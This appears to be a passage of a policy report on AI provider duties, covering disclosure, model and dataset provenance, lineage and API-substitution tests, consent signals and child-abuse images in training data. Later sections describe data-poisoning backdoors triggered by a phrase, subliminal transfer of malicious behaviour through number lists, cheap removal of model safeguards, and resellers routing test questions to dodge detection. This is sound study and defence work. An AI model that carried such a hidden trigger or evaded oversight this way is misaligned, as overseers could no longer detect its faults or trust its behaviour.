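Much of the opposition to provider duties starts from the fact that harm depends on how a model is used. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a broker that breaks securities law while using a generic AI model. It argues that the broker, which can have a dedicated compliance team, is far more likely than the model's developer to be the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That seems correct, but it is a much stronger argument against making the developer liable for the broker's violation than against requiring the developer to disclose how it tested the model.

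Deliberate misuse is a harder case, which the LessWrong discussion of *Principles for product liability with application to AI* distinguishes from user error. Designing a product to withstand mistakes is often efficient, because one change spares every user from having to be constantly careful. Designing against malice often is not, because an adversary can adapt and a malicious user could avoid the harm with almost no effort by not intending it. But people who want to cause harm will not take even an effortless precaution, so the law has to look for whoever can most easily prevent the harm among those who will respond to the law. When somebody asks a model for help with a chemical weapon, that may well be the provider, at least if the model runs on the provider's own computers.

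Small companies object that these duties favour large ones. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) points out that the costs of disclosure are largely fixed. Collecting information, drafting forms and training staff cost roughly the same for a small firm as for a large one. If documenting a model cost $200,000 a year, a startup with sales of $2 million would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on it, while a company with sales of $1 billion would spend 0.02 per cent.

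Exemptions can remove much of the burden on small firms. New York City required calorie labels only from restaurant chains with at least 15 branches, and most of SB 53 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The drawback is that an exempt company can still release a dangerous or very popular model. Moving the duties to deployers would not help small firms, since most deployers are smaller than the provider and each would face its own fixed costs.

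Disclosure can also help rivals and attackers. A competitor could copy a full list of data sources and their proportions without paying for the failed experiments behind it. Providers make a similar point in court when they claim trade secrets. An attack prompt in a published red-team report is useful to attackers until the provider fixes the weakness, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix.

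The standard reply is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. This works reasonably well for attacks, because the public can learn that a weakness exists without seeing the prompt that exploits it. It works less well for training data, because if only the regulator sees the full list, authors and researchers have to trust that the regulator has checked it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main objection applies to disclosure laws in general. They looked at several hundred American statutes, on subjects ranging from mortgages to dog breeders, and reviewed the empirical research on whether such disclosures work. They concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails, because it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, firms present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well, which rarely happens. It can also do harm. A firm that has made the required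 disclosure may find it easier to defend an oppressive contract term in court, and legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem.

How far Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of mandatory disclosure applies to foundation models depends on who reads the documents. They are mainly concerned with unsophisticated people facing unfamiliar decisions. They accept that people who regularly make the same kind of decision become expert at it, and that very simple information can work, as with the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County puts in restaurant windows. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) makes a broader claim, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the book overreaches and ignores many cases in which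 mandatory disclosure seems to work.

Regulators, researchers and software firms that compare models professionally are closer to the expert readers. One research group has already assessed 39 of the EU's public summaries, so the summaries have some readers. The objection is much stronger against plans that rely on patients or other members of the public to protect themselves by reading a system card. Disclosure may also work without many readers, if providers clean up data they would be embarrassed to describe. Studies of earlier disclosure laws give some evidence on how often firms respond this way.

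Finally, seeing a problem does not give anyone the power to fix it. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which sets out ten limitations of transparency, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object to the assumption that people who can see inside a system will therefore understand it and be able to govern it. Cobbe and colleagues use a definition of accountability in which somebody gives an account of their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A published summary provides only the account. A software firm that reads about a model's failures on medication questions can block those questions or choose another model, and a regulator with the right powers can order changes. The clinic's patient can do none of these things and may not know which model the chatbot uses.

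## Records and tests of where a model came from

The clinic, like its patient, may not know which model its chatbot uses, because the software firm could have switched models after the sale. Finding out requires either a record that someone kept and will share, or a test of the model that reveals at least part of the answer.

Model provenance is the record of who made a model and which earlier models, data and training steps it came from. It differs from integrity, which means that a file is an exact copy of the one the developer published. A downloaded model can be an exact copy and still have unknown provenance if the developer never named the model it started from. Provenance also differs from labels on AI-generated content, such as watermarks hidden in images. A watermark may help a viewer identify the generator that made a picture, but not the models or data that generator was built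 from.

### What a complete record holds

Composer 2 is a convenient example because Cursor eventually published so much about it. Most of the entries below come from *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The training data needs a separate record.

| Entry | Composer 2 | Use of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained further from Kimi K2 | Finding faults that the model may have inherited |
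| Teacher models | The model's own main output layer, which taught extra layers that speed up its answers | Tracing habits that passed through generated data |
| Training stages | Further pre-training on mostly code, an extension to longer texts, a short fine-tune on coding tasks, then reinforcement learning | Judging which of the parent's test results still apply |
| Versions | Composer 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | Knowing which product a warning concerns |
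| Licence | A modified MIT licence for Kimi K2.5, and a commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI | Knowing what the user may do and owes in return |

The version entry matters because a fault in a parent model can affect several products. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5 and that the additional data Cursor used to train it is undisclosed.

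Only Moonshot knows which other models' outputs went into Kimi K2.5. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. If any of those models' outputs went into K2.5, Composer 2 was indirectly distilled from American models that Cursor could not have listed.

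### Forms and bills of materials

The EU's Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form that covers much of a model's provenance. The provider gives the model's name, versions and licence, and describes how it trained the model. Under "model dependencies", it lists any general-purpose models already on the market that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. It also provides evidence of the model's authenticity, which can be a cryptographic hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file) if it distributes the weights, or a web address if it only offers the model as a service. Authorities and downstream firms can see parts of the form, but the public cannot.

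For Composer 2, the dependencies field would read "Kimi K2.5". A teacher model would not normally appear there, because distilling a model is not the same as modifying it. The form has a separate heading for models used to generate synthetic data, and a careful provider would name the teacher there. But a downstream firm that checked only the dependencies field would miss it.

An AI bill of materials holds similar information in a form that software can search. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a bill of materials lists the components inside a program. When researchers found a severe flaw in the logging tool Log4j in December 2021, many companies had to work out which of their products contained it, and those with good lists could do so much more easily. An AI version would let a firm search for affected products when somebody finds a fault in a base model.

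The two main formats for recording where a model came from are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. It lists each model or dataset as a separate item and records relationships between them, such as "trained on" and "ancestor of". CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since 2023. It can attach a model card to a model, and its "pedigree" section lists ancestors, descendants and variants.

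In the clinic example, the software firm's bill of materials would record that version 1.3 of the chatbot came from version 2 of the provider's model, include a hash of the exact files, and link to the provider's own bill. A program could follow such links back to the earliest ancestor model, or until it reached a firm that had not published a bill. Neither format ensures that the entries are true, and a firm can leave many of the AI fields blank.

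### What a signature proves

Signing model weights and the records that go with them lets users detect later changes. The signer runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string. Changing a single number among a trillion weights produces a different string. The signer lists the strings in a manifest and signs it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the strings and check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for this in 2025.

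A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them, which helps against an attacker who tampers with a model on a download site. It does not prove that the signer trained the model, that the accompanying record is accurate or that the model is safe. If Cursor had published the weights of Composer 2 in March 2026 with a signature and no mention of Kimi, the signature would still have been valid.

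Hashes also cannot be used to identify related models, because a single step of fine-tuning, or rounding the weights to save memory, changes the hash completely. Customers who use a model through an API never see its files, so they cannot hash them.

### Undisclosed and disputed base models

Cursor now clearly discloses the origin of Composer 2. Rush's post on the company's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes "continued pretraining on an open base model, Kimi K2.5". Cursor omitted this at launch, and the developer who exposed the omission did not need statistics, because the base model's name was visible in the tool's traffic.

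The omission raised a question about licensing as well as candour. Kimi K2.5's licence requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised partnership, which suggests that the two companies were not in dispute over this, though the partnership's terms are private. A licence can therefore create a disclosure duty that no regulator enforces and that the parties can presumably waive without the consent of customers such as Cursor's.

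Huawei's case is harder because the company denies that its model was derived from another company's. In mid-2025 it released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Within days an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub. The group had measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer and found that the pattern correlated at 0.927 with that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. It concluded that Huawei had built Pangu by training Qwen further. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had not built Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model, that it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

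A correlation as high as 0.927 means little until somebody shows how strongly unrelated models correlate on the same measure. Defenders of Pangu objected that other pairs of models also scored highly. Huawei's denial is not conclusive either, since a company that had copied a model would have good reason to deny it. Better records could have helped considerably. A developer that trained its model from scratch has checkpoints from the first days of training, when the model could barely form a sentence. Showing a full sequence of them to an independent examiner, as the K2-Horizon team has done publicly, would be strong evidence and quite expensive to fake.

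### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. In their foreword, they compare these models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

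The investigation examined three firms. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings, including details that the firms supplied. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It said that replacing one of them inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash's answer is mildly encouraging for record-keeping because it shows that a large company can produce such an inventory when the authorities ask for one.

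The third firm was Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the chairmen's finding that Anysphere plans to explore phasing out such models "because of geopolitical risk".

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Trump administration had meanwhile been considering a narrower measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story citing three unnamed people, describes a plan to require companies such as Airbnb to post their use of Chinese models on their websites. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support.

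One objection is that a model's origin does not by itself show any defect. Airbnb's copy of Qwen runs on American servers, and the weights do not send data to Alibaba just because Alibaba trained them. Even the chairmen acknowledge, in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that firms have ordinary reasons to choose these models: competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. Bot Mutiny reviewed roughly the first 20 pages of the chairmen's report and found no allegation there that any of the three firms had broken a law.

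The evidence of actual faults comes from tests. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That is a good reason to test those models, and any American model, for the same fault. The chairmen also cite an estimate that removing most of the safeguards from a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu would cost about $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. But users can remove safeguards from open-weight models wherever the developer is based.

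The chairmen's best reply is that a model may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect. If so, knowing its origin helps a buyer decide where to test more closely. Origin matters even for a model without defects, because the buyer depends on a supplier that can change its licence terms and whose government can restrict access to later versions. Neither point is a reason to label a model only as "Chinese". With a label such as "Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned by Airbnb", a security researcher would know which published tests to look up. A rule that required this detail for every model would be more useful than one that applied only to models from one country.

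### Testing lineage through answers

When records of a model's origin are missing or not trusted, an outsider can compare models directly. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a method that needs only the ability to send prompts. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derived model still answers much like its parent.

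The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model, the alleged parent and several unrelated "control" models, and records the first token of each answer. Prompts with an obvious continuation are no use, because almost any model will complete "To be or not to" with "be". The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they produce the same token. The tester then checks whether the suspect matches the alleged parent significantly more often than it matches any control, correcting for multiple comparisons.

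Suppose that over 1,000 prompts a suspect agrees with its alleged parent 62 per cent of the time and with the closest unrelated model 48 per cent of the time. The z-score is the difference between these two shares divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance:

z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) = 0.14 / 0.022 ≈ 6.4

If the suspect really agreed equally often with both models, a gap this large would occur about once in ten billion tries. (The formula treats the two shares as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Since models tend to agree on the same easy prompts, the true z is probably higher.)

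So chance is not a plausible explanation, but something other than shared ancestry could be. The inference assumes that the control models show how much agreement to expect between models with no common ancestor. Suppose the suspect and the alleged parent are both medical models whose makers independently trained them on the same journals, while all the controls are general-purpose. Then the journals could explain the whole gap. A control trained on those journals might agree with the suspect 60 per cent of the time, which would reduce z to 0.9, too low to be evidence of shared ancestry.

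Sending more prompts does not solve this. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, z against the medical control would rise from 0.9 to 2.9, and the test would be positive for a parent because of a two-point difference that may have nothing to do with derivation. Nikolić and colleagues saw a similar effect on one of their two benchmarks. Going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models that the test detected from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent.

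The evaluation covered more than 600 models from the download site Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive verdicts were correct. Nearly all its positive verdicts were correct when the tester checked for one suspected parent, as is usual in a dispute.

The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With four randomly chosen controls on the more varied benchmark, fewer than 10 per cent of positive verdicts were correct. Two of the pre-trained models on that benchmark gave the same token on 64 per cent of random prompts, a higher rate than for the suspect and its alleged parent in the example above. A raw agreement rate therefore proves very little without a baseline, and the 0.927 in the Pangu dispute has the same problem.

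These results may not hold in a dispute between large companies. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many. Most models on the varied benchmark did have a parent, so an auditor screening a population with few derived models should expect more of the matches to be false alarms. The study also assumed that the firm under suspicion was not trying to evade the test. The method loses power when the later training is very heavy, so it might well miss the parent of a model like Composer 2, for which Cursor used far more compute than the base model had taken.

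*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests candidate models one after another and returns a set that should contain every true relative at a chosen confidence level. This suits merged models, which have more than one parent. The user supplies the measure of similarity, so if that measure can't distinguish shared data from shared ancestry, the set could still wrongly include models that only share data.

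*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the developer's own records instead. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. If how well a suspect model has memorized a developer's training texts follows the order in which the developer used them, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because another firm training on the same texts would almost certainly have used a different order. This deals with the problem of the shared medical journals. However, the tests require either many tokens from the suspect model or retraining several models, and the developer must have kept a record of the order. To convince outsiders without revealing all its data, the developer could disclose only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles.

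### Comparing the weights

Open weights allow a stronger test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether two models began from separate random starting points. A network's layers contain thousands of hidden units, which can be shuffled along with their connections without changing the model's answers. Two separately trained models would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's order.

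The tester can therefore shuffle one model's units many times and see how often a shuffled copy resembles the other model as closely as the original does. If none of 999 shuffled copies does, the probability of such a result for independent models is 1 in 1,000. The researchers also found a shortcut that gives much smaller probabilities with fewer shuffles. Unlike the test on answers, the shuffling test does not depend on a choice of control models, and similar training data cannot cause a false positive, provided the training method treated all hidden units alike.

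Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, which make 210 pairs, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the original amount. The European Commission starts to treat a modifier as a provider at one-third, so the test can still identify the parent of at least some models that the EU would regard as having a new provider. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

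A firm that wanted to hide a model's origin could easily defeat the test by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that first matches units by how they respond to inputs. This version doesn't give exact probabilities, but its scores for 141 independent pairs were distributed much as true probabilities would be, and its scores for every related pair were close to zero. It works across different architectures and can show which layers Meta reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

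Neither version detects distillation. A student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent, no matter how much of its teacher's output it was trained on. Comparing weights would therefore not reveal whether Moonshot distilled American models, even if the American companies shared their weights.

### Checking what an API serves

A provider's record may accurately describe a model other than the one that answers a customer's requests. Hosting companies often compress a model to save memory, and a dishonest company could substitute a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test for such changes. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

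A fairly simple comparison of the two sets of text, with about ten answers per prompt, typically caught an altered model 77 per cent of the time. The researchers then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) that offered versions of Llama in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate, testing 31 endpoints that served the unaltered model would produce one or two false alarms on average, so most of the eleven differences were probably real. They don't prove fraud, since compression or a different setting can also cause a mismatch.

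*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found further signs of substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered mathematics and science tests differently from the official models, and a separate fingerprinting method also indicated a mismatch. The paper warns that passing a test does not prove honest service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A reseller could also recognise standard test questions and send only those to the real model.

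### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Distillation is the hardest relationship to detect from outside, and some research suggests that it can affect a student model even when the training data looks harmless. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. In their best-known example, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which a student of a cat-loving teacher replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

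In a more worrying experiment, the researchers used a teacher they had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which had also made it give malicious answers on other subjects. They again kept only numbers, and removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, whereas students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

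The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proposed that when two models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any text also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the teacher's other behaviours too. They proved a version of this for a single small training step.

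Later work has confirmed the effect but made it look more fragile. Researchers have reproduced it in small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who studied the Google model, found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper could not examine the procedure behind the most reliable results, which Cloud and colleagues obtained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not publish the details. These experiments are good evidence that hidden transfer can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens in commercial training.

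Even so, they show that reading or filtering the data does not always catch hidden traits, and that a record of synthetic data should also name the base of the model that generated it. On current evidence, such traits are unlikely to have passed this way from an American model to Kimi, because the two would have different bases. The risk would be greater if Cursor used text from Composer 2 to train another model built on Kimi K2.5.

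## Records of where training data came from

A record of dataset provenance describes the data a model learned from, most of which is missing from a record that names the model's parent. The dataset record gives the source of each batch of data, the date and method of collection, and the licence or other consent that applied. It also describes what the developer filtered out and any later changes, such as a website withdrawing its permission. The collection date matters because the content at a web address can change, for example from a harmless page to spam within three months.

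### Lawful, known and safe sources

A source can be lawful, known or safe without being the other two. Suppose a developer is collecting drug handbooks. The first, from 1910, turns up in an unlabelled folder of scans. Its copyright has expired, so training on it is lawful, but nobody knows who scanned it, and it recommends mercury for syphilis. The second is a recent but superseded edition that the developer downloaded from a pirate site. The developer knows where it came from but had no permission to copy it, and some of the doses are wrong. The third is this year's edition. Its advice is sound, but a contractor copied it without permission and didn't record the source.

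The forum in the clinic example may well have been a known and lawful source, but its members were wrong about blood thinners. Safety also depends on what the model is used for, since the same posts would do little harm in a model that only sorts messages by topic.

### A filled-in record

The datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 have seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). The answers are written in prose for people to read. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published provenance standards that instead use short fixed fields, so that software can compare datasets from different suppliers. The fields are grouped under source, provenance and use.

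The table shows how a supplier might describe an invented dataset of posts from the forum.

| Entry | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Title and issuer | "Health forum posts, version 2", from a data supplier | Datasheet: motivation. Alliance: source |
| Origin | Public threads on one named forum | Datasheet: composition. Alliance: provenance |
| Collection | Crawled on 3–9 May 2025; posts written 2009–2025 | Datasheet: collection process. Alliance: provenance |
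| Permission | The forum's terms allowed reuse in May 2025; copy attached | Datasheet: distribution. Alliance: use |
| Filtering | Removed duplicates, spam and usernames; nobody checked medical claims | Datasheet: processing |
| Intended use | Conversational style; unsuitable as a source of medical advice | Datasheet: uses. Alliance: use |
| Later changes | Version 2 omits threads that members deleted after version 1 | Datasheet: maintenance. Alliance: provenance, for the version dates |

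The fixed fields suit purchasing because a buyer's software could reject any dataset whose permission field is blank, without anybody reading a datasheet. But the most useful statement for the clinic is probably "nobody checked medical claims", and a supplier is more likely to write that in answer to an open question.

Neither format is easy to use for a model trained on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates a "data provenance card". The card works like a bibliography, so a developer who combines two collections can also combine their cards. Many developers document much less. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2 per cent of models had a model card.

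### Missing licences and withdrawn consent

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, has audited public training data three times. In its first audit, Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets to their original authors and compared the authors' licences with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. The three sites gave no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. The researchers found most of the missing licences by hand, leaving about 30 per cent of the datasets with no licence identified.

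The audit also found that 16 to 29 per cent of the labels, depending on the site, were too permissive. It counted a blank label as more permissive than a non-commercial licence, so outright mislabelling was less common than those figures imply. Of the 432 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face labelled 122 as open to commercial use, GitHub 58 and Papers with Code 7. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data.

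Even a correct licence may cover only the finished dataset, not the sources it was built from. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets and traced each one's sources. Measured by quantity, 21 per cent of the text carried a non-commercial licence, but 99.8 per cent had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources. Often this was because the text came from a model whose owner forbids using its output to build competing products. It is disputed whether such terms bind someone who only downloads the dataset later.

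Permission can also change after collection. Websites use a file called robots.txt to specify what crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may fetch. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains used in three large text collections, using archived copies of the sites from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that fully barred at least one AI-related crawler accounted for about 1 per cent of the text. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7 per cent, and at least 28 per cent for the most important sources in one collection, C4. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4, and often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt.

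C4 dates from a crawl in April 2019, so these later restrictions removed nothing from existing copies. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found signs of a similar lag in CommonPool, a collection of image links and captions built from the web archive Common Crawl. Although Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the researchers found 353,000 robots.txt files that named its crawler. They suspect that many owners withdrew consent after Common Crawl had copied their pages.

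More recent measurements differ widely because they cover different sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler and 9.5 per cent fully blocked Common Crawl's. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million ordinary sites in five European countries and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic.

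Default settings from website platforms and hosting companies produced 15 to 78 per cent of the opt-outs, depending on the country, so often the site's owner had not chosen to opt out. A record of "consent" based on robots.txt may therefore reflect a software company's decision, whether or not the site opted out. Lawenda also found that lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because they leave out sites that block its crawler.

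### The publishers of datasets

Dataset publishers have no duties as providers under the AI Act. But the cost argument for placing duties on providers also applies to dataset publishers, since a publisher can check a dataset once for everyone who downloads it.

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse found through LAION-5B. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gave the count as 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset.

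LAION's leaders had acknowledged in public chats in 2021 that such images might get into the dataset, according to 404 Media, and LAION had run filters before release. But it apparently had not compared its images with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes, which can identify a known image without anyone having to look at it. LAION had computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could have made the comparison months before Thiel's report if those organisations had shared their lists.

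LAION (2024) reports that it cleaned up the dataset afterwards by matching it against 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian organisations, as well as Thiel's own list, and removing 2,236 links. Many of these were probably already dead. The British list produced only 18 matches, the Canadian one 1,129 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap, so a developer that relied on one list could have missed nearly all the matches. LAION concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough.

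LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The release did not affect models that developers had already trained on the old data. Those developers had downloaded the images themselves and could have scanned them before training. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel wanted such models withdrawn, and one older version of Stable Diffusion remained easily available until about the time of the re-release.

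Common Crawl, an American non-profit, faces a dispute over permission to collect news articles. According to PPC Land, The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of paywalled news articles. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director replied that its crawler does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls, and denied that the organisation had lied to publishers (Skrenta, 2025). Both accounts could be true, because some news sites send the full article to every visitor and use a browser script to hide it. A crawler that does not run the script receives the full text.

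Publishers could have found this out by checking what their own sites send to crawlers. Checking whether Common Crawl has deleted anything is much harder. Skrenta says Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication, so it leaves pages it is asked to delete out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. A page missing from the search results may therefore still be in the archive. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers, but The Atlantic found them still available.

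Common Crawl (2025) began publishing these requests in September 2025 because many of its users were unaware of them. Before then, AI developers could not easily have known about them. A developer can now check the list, but it needs to have recorded which dated crawls it used. In June 2026 a trade body for American digital publishers demanded that Common Crawl delete its member publishers' articles. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* describes a lawsuit against another supplier of training data.

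Police may be unable to investigate child sexual abuse images found in training data if there is no record of where the images came from. In 2025 Amazon scanned data for its models, removed suspected abuse images before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes such reports to the police. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that NCMEC considered these reports "inactionable" because they contained almost nothing about where the images came from. Other companies had sent far fewer reports, but with more detail. Amazon said it did not have the details because of how it had sourced the data, and the law did not require it to supply them.

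Amazon (2026) has since told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, in an April letter, that human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reported items as abuse images, about one in 250, and that it had retracted the other reports. It had also given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images "where available", so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. If Amazon had included the addresses from the start, investigators could have begun months earlier. Amazon has promised to include such information in future reports where available.

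### Planted documents

Attackers may deliberately add malicious documents to training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such documents it takes to plant a hidden fault in a language model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens.

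The new result suggests that attackers do not need to control a fixed percentage of the data to poison a model. Earlier work had assumed that they did, which would make large models much harder to poison. However, the largest model tested was small by current standards, and the planted fault only made it produce gibberish. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the fault.

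Ordinary tests can easily miss such a fault, because the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. A source record cannot detect the fault either, but it helps once someone discovers that a certain website carried malicious pages in a certain month. A provider that recorded addresses and dates can look up whether it copied those pages and which of its models trained on them. If the record lists only "web data", the provider has to suspect every model. Hashes also help, because the content behind a link can change after the dataset's publisher checks it.

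### Duties to keep records in the EU and China

The AI Act requires a model's technical documentation to cover the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources. The AI Office can request this documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed it must be, so it is unclear whether a provider would have to name individual sources, such as a particular health forum.

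Providers must also have a copyright policy that sets out how they identify and respect machine-readable opt-outs from text and data mining. Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise that crawlers they run, or that others run for them, will obey robots.txt and not circumvent paywalls. It is less clear what a provider must check when it downloads an archive that somebody else has made, such as Common Crawl. Many providers do this, so the AI Office should probably clarify this.

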